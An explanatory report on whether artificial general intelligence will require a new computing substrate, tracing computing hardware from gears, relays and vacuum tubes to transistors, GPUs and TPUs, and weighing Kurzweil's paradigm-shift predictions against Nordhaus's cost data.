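# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Needs a New Computing Substrate

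## What is a computing substrate, and what would it mean to need a new one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. A computing substrate consists of the physical devices and signals a machine uses to store and change information, such as relays, transistor switches or beams of light. Today's AI runs on digital silicon chips. Engineers have changed the substrate several times. *The physics of novel computation* (Sidney Perkowitz, 2026) lists electromechanical relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits in CMOS, the silicon transistor technology that almost all present chips use. The question is whether AGI will require another such change or whether digital silicon chips are enough.

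Computing does not require electronics. A writer in the science magazine Nautilus defines a computer as anything that takes in information, changes it in a controllable way and delivers new information, and notes that people have tried computing with gears, fluids, DNA and living cells. This definition is a bit too broad, since almost any object turns one state into another. *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (2026) restates a stricter test devised by Horsman and colleagues. Someone reads a physical system's starting state as a number and does the calculation on paper, then lets the system run and reads its final state as a number. If the two answers agree to within a chosen tolerance ε, the system performed that calculation. Pouring two measured volumes of water into a jug passes this test for addition, with an ε that depends on how precisely someone can read the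 jug.

### Four layers of a machine

The lowest level is the **device**, the physical part that changes state. In a CMOS chip, the device is the transistor, a switch controlled by voltage.

The **signal** is the way a physical quantity represents a number. Digital machines restore every signal to one of a few fixed values, so a small disturbance is removed at the next switch. Analogue machines compute with continuously varying quantities. A current of 3.7 milliamps might represent 3.7, and any noise in the current becomes an error in the number. Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, points out that the high energy use of digital machines makes it possible to run exactly the same model on physically different hardware. The type of signal does not depend on the type of device. *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (2025) describes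 digital logic gates that work by elastic deformation or fluid flow, and a transistor can also carry an analogue signal.

The **architecture** determines where memory and arithmetic are located and how data moves between them. Most computers follow John von Neumann's 1945 proposal, in which the processor and memory are separate and one channel between them carries both data and instructions. **Software** is everything that runs on the architecture, including the algorithm.

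Engineers often divide the stack into more layers. The chip industry's roadmap, IRDS's *Beyond CMOS* (2023), starts from the "computational state variable" (such as the position of a bead on an abacus or the charge in a CMOS circuit) and goes up through device, material and data representation to architecture. The computer scientist Thomas Conte (2020) uses nine layers, from device to algorithm, and ranks proposals by how much of the stack they change. "More Moore", meaning ever smaller transistors, changes the least, and computing without von Neumann's layout changes the most.

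Layers matter because engineers can often replace one without changing the rest. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* that each layer depends only on the interface of the layer below, not on how that layer works inside. For example, programs from four decades ago still run on today's x86 processors. A better switch could therefore, in principle, be introduced without changing existing AI software. An analogue or quantum machine could not run that software unchanged, because it breaks the interface.

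### Today's AI machine in plain terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers, its weights. Each unit in the network multiplies every incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function f:

y_i = f(Σ_j w_ij x_j)

A layer of such units multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, one pass through one layer takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. The multiplications do not depend on each other, so a chip can do thousands at once. A central processing unit (CPU) typically has between four and 32 powerful cores, by Perkowitz's count, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) has hundreds to thousands of simpler ones, which is why AI moved to GPUs. Chips used for this matrix arithmetic, including GPUs and Google's tensor processing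 units (TPUs), are called accelerators. Their speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

Training sets the weights. For a language model, the machine works through trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), predicts each next token, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. According to Perkowitz, the largest training runs use up to 100,000 GPUs and draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. Inference means running the finished model, usually with fixed weights. It needs less power at any one moment but continues for as long as people use the model.

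Fetching a model's weights from memory often takes longer than doing arithmetic on them. According to Lin and colleagues, a processor core finishes an operation in about one nanosecond, while a fetch from main memory takes about 100. This gap is one aspect of the memory wall, the limit that arises because the speed of moving data to a processor improves more slowly than the speed of its arithmetic. Designers therefore place accelerators beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory chips. In lecture slides from 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy says HBM has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per reference, but does not reduce delay.

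Another remedy is to keep the weights on the processor chip. The chip company Groq does this, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, added Groq's technology to its systems in 2026. According to Jon Peddie's *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* (2026), each chip has 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth but only 500 megabytes of memory, so a rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes. Both HBM and Groq's design relieve the memory wall using digital CMOS.

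### Which changes count as a new substrate

From here on, a new substrate means a change of device or signal. The table applies that definition to the changes people most often call new kinds of computing.

| Change | What changes | New substrate? |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Architecture and software: many simple cores in place of a few versatile ones | No |
| GPU to TPU | Architecture and software: a layout specialised for matrix multiplication | No |
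| Ordinary chip to wafer-sized chip | Architecture: far more cores and memory on one piece of silicon | No |
| In-memory computing on silicon, digital | Architecture: arithmetic moves to where the weights are | No |
| In-memory computing on silicon, analogue | Architecture and signal, sometimes the device too | Yes |
| Optical chips | Device and signal, usually with electronic memory alongside | Yes, for the optical part |
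| Quantum processors | All four layers | Yes |
| Living neurons | All four layers | Yes |

Size alone does not move a chip into the "yes" rows. Cerebras makes chips as large as a dinner plate, with over 4 trillion transistors, according to the investment newsletter Rational Optimist Society in *The chip rebellion is on*. Those transistors are all still digital switches.

Other definitions are broader or narrower than the one used here. In a talk reported by MIT Technology Review, Naveen Rao, then an Intel vice president, described any chip as a substrate for handling information. Some writers go further and include the whole programmable setting in which an algorithm runs, which makes the move from CPU to GPU a change of substrate. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It surveys networks that compute through the intrinsic dynamics of a material,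 and it excludes neuromorphic chips (chips modelled on nerve cells) in standard silicon, even those that mix digital and analogue signals. A silicon chip that computes with analogue currents is therefore a new substrate by the rule used here, but it does not qualify in that survey.

There are two reasons to draw the line at device and signal. The changes from relay to tube to transistor were changes of device, so an argument from that history applies to the same kind of change. And the physical limits people cite against digital chips, such as heat and the energy of a switching event, belong mainly to these two layers.

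The rule gives some awkward results. In-memory computing, which means doing arithmetic in the same devices that store the numbers, is a new substrate in its analogue version but not in its digital one, although the same factory could make both. Specialists also classify the chips differently. Peddie lists IBM's NorthPole under analogue in-memory computing, while Perkowitz discusses it among brain-inspired designs that engineers implement digitally. NorthPole is a digital chip, so it is not a new substrate. *Conventional Silicon as an Unconventional Computing Substrate* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that ordinary CMOS is itself a noisy physical medium, which researchers could treat as an unconventional substrate. If a machine used that noise in its calculation, the signal would have changed, and the chip would be a new substrate under the rule even though it looked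 the same.

Real machines also combine substrates. Hard disks store bits magnetically, and data centres already send data between chips as light. Neither gives a data centre a new computing substrate in any interesting sense, so the test should apply to the parts that do the arithmetic and hold the weights while the machine runs. A smaller transistor, or one made of a new material, is still a transistor, so it does not count as a new substrate.

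### A new algorithm is not a new substrate

Many people who doubt that current AI will lead to AGI do not object to the chips it runs on. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) places this among the main objections to calling language models generally intelligent. If Chollet is right, running the same network on light or living cells would not help, because the calculation would be the same. A learning method that met his objection might also run well on GPUs. So his argument, however strong it is against current models, is not evidence that AGI needs a new substrate.

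The two are not fully independent, though, because hardware favours some algorithms over others. Peddie notes that spiking chips, which communicate by brief pulses and spend energy only when a pulse fires, suit sparse signals, while transformers, the networks behind present language models, need dense arithmetic on very large matrices. Hinton makes the related point that analogue machines need a learning procedure that works without a good model of the hardware's own properties. Someone could therefore coherently hold that the right algorithm for AGI exists but runs far too slowly on digital chips. Supporting that view takes evidence both that AGI requires this algorithm and that digital hardware runs it badly, and people who argue this way often supply only the second.

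### Three meanings of "need"

"AGI needs new hardware" can mean three things.

**Impossible without it.** On this reading, no digital machine, however large or fast, could be an AGI. Supporting this claim would require a theoretical argument that general intelligence needs some capacity digital computation cannot provide. The failures of current models are poor support, because a weak algorithm or too little training would produce the same failures. A single digital AGI would refute the claim. Even Fischer and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about other substrates, rely little on it. They describe things that electronics alone cannot do, but their examples are tasks such as processing molecules directly inside living tissue. Their case for new hardware in AI rests mostly on energy and data movement.

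**AGI could be possible without a new substrate but too slow, costly or power-hungry.** The evidence for this claim is how many operations AGI takes, how much money and electricity they use, and how fast those amounts are falling. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as Perkowitz notes, and this is a large part of why people suspect that silicon is the wrong material. Whether a machine is too costly depends on the budget. One that needs its own power station is out of reach for a university but may be acceptable to a large company. Peddie makes a claim of this kind. He expects optical and neuromorphic chips to become economically necessary as data centres run short of power, and pictures operators choosing between a new substation and optical coprocessors. He does not argue that AGI is impossible on digital chips. His efficiency figures for optical processors are mostly manufacturers'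 claims from before commercial release, so they are weak evidence for the timing. An extreme cost claim is close to a claim of impossibility, since a computer that needed the output of a star could not be built in practice. But it would still rest on evidence about cost, and a better algorithm could overturn it.

On one view, digital chips would be enough for AGI, but engineers will probably replace them before anyone builds it. The slow search for a replacement for CMOS, the technology behind today's digital chips, gives some reason to doubt this timing. *Emerging Research Devices* (2011), from ITRS, the chip industry's roadmap at the time, listed inventing a technology "eventually to replace CMOS" among the difficult challenges for 2018 to 2026. The 2023 update of its successor, IRDS, still lists inventing technologies with the potential to replace CMOS. In 2026, CMOS is still in place.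 These entries were research goals, not forecasts, but they show how long such a goal can go unmet. Perkowitz judges that most of the alternatives are at the proof-of-principle or pre-commercial stage and may never reach wide use. Even if a new substrate did arrive first, that alone would not show that AGI depended on it.

### What counts as AGI

The answer also depends on what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the depth of its cognitive skills. It scores systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities. A 2023 DeepMind analysis compared nine definitions. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it treated cognitive and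 metacognitive abilities (such as knowing when to ask for clarification) as prerequisites, and physical abilities as something that adds generality but isn't required. All of these are close to the definition used in this report, which covers the full range of intellectual work.

Under a loose enough definition of AGI, the question is already settled. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived". If he is right, digital chips were enough and the impossibility claim is false. But Huang sells the chips, and OpenAI itself stopped short of claiming AGI. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, a contributor's article in Entrepreneur, also points out that there is no agreed test that could settle the matter.

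A stricter definition of AGI that included physical work, such as nursing or plumbing, would make the cost argument for a new substrate considerably stronger. The machine would need a body, and unless it could rely on a radio link to a data centre, its computing would have to run on the power a robot can carry. Fischer and colleagues already treat energy and internal data transport as major constraints for AI on small devices. Physical work would strengthen the impossibility argument much less, because digital computers can already control a robot arm, even though the task is hard.

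## How did computing move from gears to microprocessors?

Over almost four centuries, people have calculated with gears, electrical contacts, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices and estimated that the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Until the 1940s, computing improved by about 3% a year, which was probably close to the average for the whole economy. His statistical test puts the start of faster improvement in 1944, when engineers were replacing moving parts with electronics, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

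### Gears and punched cards

Blaise Pascal built the earliest surviving calculator in 1642, which added numbers with interlocking wheels. In such a machine, each wheel stands for one decimal digit, and a wheel that turns past 9 pushes the next one forward by one place. Leibniz's machine of 1673 could also subtract, multiply and divide. Nordhaus estimates that makers produced fewer than 100 working calculators before 1800.

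The English mathematician Charles Babbage wanted to automate long calculations. His Difference Engine was designed to produce mathematical tables using only addition. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and the gaps always grow by 2. To get the next square, the machine adds 2 to 7, then adds the resulting 9 to 16, which gives 25. In 1834 Babbage conceived the Analytical Engine, which would have taken its instructions from punched cards and chosen between steps according to earlier results. The computer scientist Brian Coghlan classes this design as Turing complete, meaning that with enough memory and time it could carry out any calculation a modern computer can. The charts in his *History of the early ideas of computers* (2012) date the first finished machines in that class to 1945 and 1946.

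Babbage finished neither engine. Coghlan lists the simpler one as completed at London's Science Museum in 1991, so Nordhaus appears to be mistaken in writing that a modern attempt to build it failed. Gears were therefore good enough for Babbage's tables, but they were slow, and precise parts were expensive to make in his day.

Calculators became common only when offices needed them. Dorr Felt and William Burroughs introduced keyboard machines in the mid-1880s, and makers produced about 780,000 calculators between 1911 and 1920. In a comparison the Burroughs company published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and one and a half minutes by machine. A person still had to key in every number, so the speed of the clerk's hands limited the work.

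Herman Hollerith's tabulator, designed for jobs such as the 1890 US census, removed that limit for counting. Clerks punched each person's details into a card as holes. The machine pressed pins against the card, and each pin that passed through a hole closed an electrical circuit that moved a counter forward by one. In a US government trial in 1889, the tabulator counted 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about two seconds a card. It could not subtract, multiply or divide. Later tabulators could do more, and IBM, which grew out of Hollerith's company, made them until 1984.

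### Relays and vacuum tubes

A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. Current in its coil pulls a metal arm, which closes a second circuit. That circuit can feed the coils of other relays, so a network of them can carry out logic as well as count. Telephone companies already used relays in huge numbers. In 1937 George Stibitz of Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company, wired some into a device that added two-bit numbers.

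In Berlin, Konrad Zuse had built a mechanical binary calculator, the Z1, and then rebuilt the design with relays. In May 1941 he finished an improved version, the Z3, which read its instructions from punched film and worked on 22-bit numbers. According to an earlier working paper by Nordhaus, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), it did 1.7 additions a second and took about three seconds to multiply. The Harvard Mark I, a larger relay machine from 1944, did 3.3 additions a second. By the paper's figures, its cost per operation was about the same as a clerk's, although estimates of its construction cost range from about $200,000 to $500,000. Its advantage was that it could follow a long list of steps without a clerk.

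A relay takes thousandths of a second to switch because its arm has to move. A vacuum tube moves only electrons. A heated filament gives them off inside an evacuated glass bulb, and a voltage on a wire grid lets them through or stops them. John Ambrose Fleming made the first tube, without a grid, in 1904, and radio engineers used tubes for decades before anyone calculated with them. One reason for the delay was that a machine with thousands of tubes stops when any important one burns out. Tommy Flowers, a British Post Office engineer, knew from telephone equipment that tubes rarely failed if they were left on. His Colossus, which helped break German ciphers from the end of 1943, read paper tape at 5,000 characters a second.

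ENIAC, which John Mauchly and Presper Eckert built at the University of Pennsylvania, did 5,000 additions a second in 1946, about 1,500 times as many as the Mark I, which was only two years older. No later change of device brought such a large jump. Relays remained in use for a while, and in 1957 Antonín Svoboda completed a relay computer in Czechoslovakia that took the majority answer from three arithmetic units, so that one faulty unit could not spoil the result.

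ENIAC had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and drew about 150 kilowatts, most of which became heat. The tubes were also hard to miniaturise. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), the inventor says engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could go no smaller and still hold the vacuum. Kurzweil, who sees the whole sequence of computing devices as one exponential curve, is not a historian of electronics, and heat and tube failures were at least as pressing as size.

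### Transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors

The transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, controls a current inside a solid semiconductor, so it needs neither a hot filament nor a vacuum. The first transistor computers were slower than the best tube machines. In 1956 the Japanese ETL Mark III did about 1,800 additions a second, while IBM's tube-based 704 did 42,000. But the Mark III's parts cost about $8,000, and the 704 cost $2 million. In 1959 IBM brought out the 7090, a large transistor machine with about 3.5 times the computing power of the 704 on Nordhaus's index, at 40% of the cost per operation. Switching to transistors brought a modest gain at first, and much larger gains followed as engineers improved and shrank them. The transistor became the normal choice for new computers about 13 years after its invention.

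By then the problem was wiring, because workers had to mount every transistor separately and connect it to the others, and each joint could fail. Long wires also slowed the machine, because even light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Jack Kilby in 1958 and Robert Noyce in 1959 worked out ways to make an integrated circuit, which has several components in one piece of semiconductor. Noyce's version also included the wiring between them. IBM's System/360 of 1964 was a halfway step, with separate transistors on small ceramic modules. Integrated circuits became standard around 1970.

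Processors were still made of many chips assembled on circuit boards. The microprocessor began in 1971, when Intel put a simple processor on a single chip, the 4004. Early microprocessors were cheaper and smaller than other processors, but not faster. The IBM PC of 1981 had less than 1% of the computing power of the CDC 6600, a supercomputer from 1964, but its cost per operation was about 26 times lower. Microprocessors took over small machines first. By 2000 a $2,500 Dell PC had about twice the computing power of a Cray-2, a $10 million supercomputer from 1985. Large machines eventually used microprocessors too. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest supercomputer in 2006, had 131,072 processors.

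Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation halved a little more often than every two years between 1945 and 1980, and about every 13 months after that. The faster period came entirely after the last change in the type of device, when engineers were shrinking the same kind of silicon transistor.

### Dates, speeds and costs

The table compares typical machines, using data from the appendix to *The Progress of Computing*. It approximates switching time by the length of one clock cycle, which is an upper limit because a signal usually passes through several devices in one cycle.

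| Device | Invented | Standard in new machines | Example | One clock cycle | Additions per second | Calculations per dollar (clerk = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand arithmetic | – | – | Clerk, 1890 | – | 0.07 | 1 |
| Gears | 1642 | 1890s, in offices | Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | – | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Electrical contacts | 1880s | 1900s, for tabulating | Hollerith tabulator, 1890 | – | 0.53 | 2 |
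| Relay | 1830s | Never | Zuse Z3, 1941 | 190 milliseconds | 1.7 | 12 |
| Vacuum tube | 1904 | About 1950 | ENIAC, 1946 | 10 microseconds | 5,000 | 250 |
| Separate transistors | 1947 | About 1960 | CDC 6600, 1964 | 100 nanoseconds | 3.3 million | 630,000 |
| Integrated circuits | 1958 | About 1970 | IBM 370/168-3, 1975 | 80 nanoseconds | 6.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Microprocessor | 1971 | 1980s | IBM PC, 1981 | 210 nanoseconds | – | 17 million |
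| Microprocessor | – | – | Dell 1 GHz PC, 2000 | 1 nanosecond | – | 270 billion |

The figures in the last column may be inaccurate. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, which reproduces the appendix, warns that its figures differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. The table therefore gives ratios instead of dollars, which helps only if the error is similar for every machine. Nordhaus also warns of large errors in the figures for years before 1945, and the Z3's price leaves out Zuse's own labour.

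### How Bush's differential analyser solved an equation

Alongside these digital machines, engineers built analogue ones. The best known is the differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built between 1928 and 1931. It solved differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had suggested such a machine in 1876. Bush (1931) explains in *The Differential Analyzer* that nobody at the time could build an integrator that was both accurate and strong enough to drive other parts.

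An integrator is a device that adds up a changing quantity. In Bush's design, a small wheel rests on a flat, turning disc. If the wheel sits at a distance w from the centre and the disc turns by a small angle dv, the surface under the wheel moves by w × dv, and the wheel turns in proportion. The total turn of the wheel, u, is therefore

u = K ∫ w dv

where K is a constant that depends on the size of the wheel. Moving the wheel outwards makes it turn faster. The wheel can slip if it has to push anything heavy, so Bush added a torque amplifier, a pair of drums turning in opposite directions. MIT's *Vannevar Bush's Differential Analyzer* shows how it strengthens the wheel's output to drive the gears.

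Bush's simplest example is a ball thrown straight up, with air resistance proportional to its speed. If x is the height, t the time, g gravity and k the strength of the air resistance, then

d²x/dt² + k dx/dt + g = 0

Integrating once gives an equation for the speed:

dx/dt = −∫ (k dx/dt + g) dt

The operators assign one long shaft to each quantity and connect the shafts in this way:

1. A motor turns the shaft for time, t.
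2. A pair of gears connected to the speed shaft, dx/dt, multiplies the speed by k.
3. An adding gear combines the result with g, so that another shaft shows k dx/dt + g.
4. That shaft sets the position of the wheel on one integrator, while the time shaft turns its disc. The output, with its direction reversed, is the speed. The operators connect it back to the speed shaft from step 2.
5. The speed shaft also sets the wheel on a second integrator. The output of that integrator is the height, x, and pens plot height and speed against time.

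Step 4 closes a loop, because the speed shaft helps to set the integrator that drives it. The connected gears can move only in a way that satisfies the equation. The wheels' starting positions set the starting speed. Suppose the ball leaves at 20 metres per second, k is 0.1 per second and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The first integrator's wheel starts at 0.1 × 20 + 9.8 = 11.8, so the ball initially loses speed at 11.8 metres per second each second. The wheel moves inwards as the ball slows. The ball's speed reaches zero after about 1.86 seconds, at a height of 18 metres.

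This equation is easy to solve on paper. The machine was more useful when air resistance followed an irregular measured curve, which can make the mathematics very hard. For such a curve, the operators replaced the gears with a table carrying a plot of it, and someone turned a crank to keep a pointer on the line. Bush wrote that the harder problem was "but little more difficult than before" for the machine.

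His machine had six integrators and could solve equations up to the sixth order. Once the plots and diagrams were ready, setting up a problem took a few hours and solving it typically took about ten minutes. Each unit was accurate to about one part in a thousand, though the whole machine was usually somewhat less accurate. Small errors in following a curve often cancelled out, but slack in the gears and slipping wheels were a constant problem.

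### Why digital machines replaced analogue ones

Digital machines did not replace analogue ones quickly. The Rockefeller Differential Analyzer, a successor at MIT, weighed almost 100 tons and contained about 2,000 vacuum tubes and several thousand relays. During the Second World War it calculated artillery firing tables and the shapes of radar antennas. Owens (1986), in *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer*, calls it the most important computer in the United States at the end of the war. ENIAC was a digital rival for the same work, and Coghlan's chart labels it an electronic differential analyser.

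After the war, engineers replaced discs and wheels with amplifiers and capacitors, which integrate a voltage over time. These electronic analogue computers stayed in use into the 1960s and 1970s, especially for simulating aircraft, missiles and industrial plants. All the integrators worked at once, so a larger set of equations needed more integrators but no more time. Early digital computers did one step at a time. Suppose a flight simulator has to update ten equations 1,000 times a second, and each equation takes 50 operations per update. It would need 500,000 operations a second, far beyond the IBM 704 of 1956 but within reach of the CDC 6600 of 1964.

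Digital machines had other advantages from the start, the first of which was precision. One part in a thousand is about ten bits, and each extra decimal digit on an analogue machine means building every part ten times more accurately. Bush had dropped the electrical integrators of an earlier machine when he wanted one more decimal place. The Harvard Mark I worked with 23 digits, and its designers could have added another by adding more of the same parts.

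Drift was another problem, because a small constant error in an integrator keeps accumulating. In an electronic integrator that adds up its input voltage second by second, an input error of one thousandth of a volt becomes an output error of one volt after 1,000 seconds. Digital signals do not drift this way, because each switch restores them to their proper levels. Digital machines do make errors by rounding numbers and treating time as a series of small steps, but programmers can reduce these errors by using more digits and smaller steps.

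Setting up a new problem also took longer on an analogue machine. The Computer History Museum's *Bush's Analog Solution* notes that operators had to set up Bush's machine "laboriously" for each one. ENIAC was originally slow to set up too, because its operators programmed it by moving cables and setting switches. Once engineers learned to store programs in memory, a digital machine could switch from a ballistics problem to a payroll without rewiring. The cost of a digital operation also fell about 10,000-fold between ENIAC and the IBM 370/168-3 of 1975, on Nordhaus's figures, so doing the steps one at a time stopped being a serious handicap for most work.

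### What stayed the same

Storing a program in memory also separated it from any particular device. In June 1945 John von Neumann described a machine that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data. The "Baby", a small machine at Manchester, ran the first program stored this way on 21 June 1948. A stored program is a list of numbers, so any device that can hold the numbers and carry out the instructions they represent can run it.

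Memory and arithmetic could change substrate separately. The Cambridge machine EDSAC (1949) stored numbers as pulses travelling through tubes of mercury, and the Manchester machines stored them as spots of charge on a cathode-ray tube. IBM used memory made of small magnetic rings in its vacuum-tube machines and kept it in the 7090, which used transistors. Semiconductor memory replaced the rings in the 1970s.

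Each early computer had its own set of instructions, so a new model could force programmers to rewrite their work even if it used the same underlying device, such as the vacuum tube. Programming languages such as Fortran, which dates from 1954, let people write one program and have another program, a compiler, translate it for each machine. System/360 gave a whole range of computers the same basic instructions, so a program for a small model could run on a larger one. A program's logic then carried over from one device to the next. IBM created Fortran for a vacuum-tube computer, and Nordhaus later had a colleague run a small Fortran program on a Dell PC to check his index. The PC did a trillion additions in 315 seconds.

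*The Progress of Computing* concludes that the previous four decades of improvement had relied on "a largely unchanged core technology", the stored program and, later, the microprocessor. Analogue machines had no equivalent, so someone had to arrange the shafts or wires again to solve the same equation on another machine.

### From CPUs to GPUs and TPUs

The most recent large change for neural networks was in the architecture, not the type of device. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer make CPUs much faster by raising the clock speed, because the chips got too hot. They added more processor cores instead, but most existing programs ran their steps in order and could not use many cores.

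Chip makers had already developed GPUs for video games, which repeat the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels. The matrix arithmetic of neural networks is just as repetitive. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for other kinds of work. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network on two gaming GPUs and won a major competition by a wide margin. Within a few years, GPUs became the standard hardware for training neural networks.

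Google went further and designed a chip for neural networks alone, the TPU, which it put into its data centres in 2015. The first version had a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. Each one passed numbers directly to its neighbours, so the chip had to read and write memory much less often. The chip used 8-bit numbers, much less precise than those in most scientific computing, and could run trained networks but not train them. Its clock ran at 0.7 GHz, slower than an ordinary PC's. But with 65,536 multipliers, each doing a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, it could do up to about 92 trillion operations a second.

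This change disrupted software more than the change from tubes to transistors did. A program written for a CPU gets no benefit from a GPU until someone rewrites its heavy arithmetic to run on the GPU. Researchers now mostly avoid that work by using libraries such as PyTorch, which translate the same network description for different chips.

Nordhaus's figures end in 2006, before this change. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, looked at later years and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly when they included new types of chip and cloud computing. It has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

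## Does the history of computing predict another change of substrate?

The slowdown since the mid-2010s could mean that silicon is nearing its limits and that another change of device is coming. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known argument for expecting one. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) sorts a century of computing into five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators such as those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and levelling off as it nears its limits. This levelling off pushes money and effort towards a successor, which starts its own S-curve, and the successive curves together form one long rise.

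His evidence is a chart of 49 machines, which plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. By his reading this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He explains the speeding up with a small model, in which V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending on computing, and C₁ and C₂ are constants:

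V = C₁W and W = C₂ ∫ N V dt

In the model, better computers help people learn to build better computers, so W, the knowledge of how to build them, grows exponentially even if spending stays flat. If spending also grows exponentially, W grows faster than exponentially. But the model has no variable for the type of device, so it gives the same growth whether engineers refine one kind of switch for a century or replace it every ten years. The prediction of a new substrate therefore rests entirely on the S-curves.

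Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional. Chips are flat, while the brain packs its connections into a volume. In 2001 his candidates included stacked silicon, optical computing and DNA, but he was keenest on carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders of carbon about a nanometre wide. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has a section headed "Nanotubes Are Still the Best Bet". Although he predicted a new substrate, he did not think human-level AI depended on it. In his 2009 interview with the Computer History Museum, he expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by 2019 "even using conventional silicon".

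### What happened to the predictions

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that it would end "no later than the year 2019", and in 2009 he moved the date to about 2020. He was partly right, because the doubling has slowed but not stopped.

In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced a research chip with nearly 100 billion transistors in the area of a fingernail, almost twice the density of its 2021 chip. Density therefore took about five years to double, instead of two. The gain comes from stacking, and Jacobs, in *IBM unveils sub-1-nanometer chip architecture that stacks 100 billion transistors*, describes the basic unit as two transistors bonded one above the other. IBM calls the technology "0.7 nanometre", but such names stopped matching physical sizes years ago, and the silicon sheets inside are about 5 nanometres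 thick. IBM projects at least another decade of scaling, but this is a forecast about its own product, and production is still about five years away according to IO+'s *IBM unveils first sub-1-nanometer chip technology* (2026).

The nanotube prediction did worse. In a talk published in late 2007, Kurzweil (2007) said that a nanotube-based circuit was "due to hit the market next year". He probably meant the memory chip of a start-up called Nantero, though he did not name it. In November 2007, The Register's *Start-up aims nanotube memory at iPods, phones and servers* (2007) reported that Nantero promised consumer products in 2008, but its reporter doubted the date. The doubt was reasonable, because Nantero repeatedly postponed its launch. In 2002 the company had said it would be on the market within two years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *With $31.5 Million in New Funds, Nantero Keeps Up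 the Good Fight*. Tom's Hardware's *Nantero to roll out Carbon Nanotube memory in 2007* then reported a launch date of 2007, and eeNews Analog's *First carbon nanotube NRAM products due in 2020, says Nantero* reported one of 2020.

In an August 2022 interview, StatNano's *Leading a Carbon Nanotube Innovator Out of the Valley of Death*, Nantero's chief executive, Rob Snowberger, said the company was unprofitable, had supplied small batches for niche uses such as space missions, and would have a competitive chip in 24 months. In December 2023, *Carbon Nanotube Memory Device (NRAM®)* (Sen, 2023) still called NRAM an "emerging memory".

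IEEE Spectrum's *Carbon Nanotube Memory Company's Ship May Finally Come In* gives some reasons why Nantero's memory was delayed. Nantero had to cut impurities to below 10 parts per billion, when nobody had got them under 1%. Chip factories refused to buy or modify equipment for it. Flash memory, which it hoped to replace, kept getting better. Snowberger added that an attempt to compete with ordinary computer memory, which manufacturers had been refining for 60 years, failed because a small share of cells were bad.

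### How well the pattern holds

Kurzweil calls the 49 machines on his chart "famous", which is a problem because machines often become famous for being unusually fast or cheap for their time, and people forget the others. In 2007 he pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had plotted different computers and found the same progression. This makes it less likely that Kurzweil just picked convenient examples, but hindsight may still have influenced both men's choices.

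Nordhaus's larger set of 253 devices is a better check, and it supports rapid growth after the Second World War but contradicts the chart for the years before the war. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would be a gain of about 10,000-fold. In Nordhaus's data, calculations per dollar rose only about 55-fold between the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 and ENIAC in 1946. The two men measure cost differently, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of nearly 200. The early part of the smooth curve therefore looks doubtful, and it includes two of the four paradigm changes.

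Kurzweil's curve has also been wrong in recent years. He forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4070, a gaming GPU released that year for $599, does about 2.9 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, roughly 400 times less per dollar than he forecast. Neural networks can use numbers with fewer bits, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

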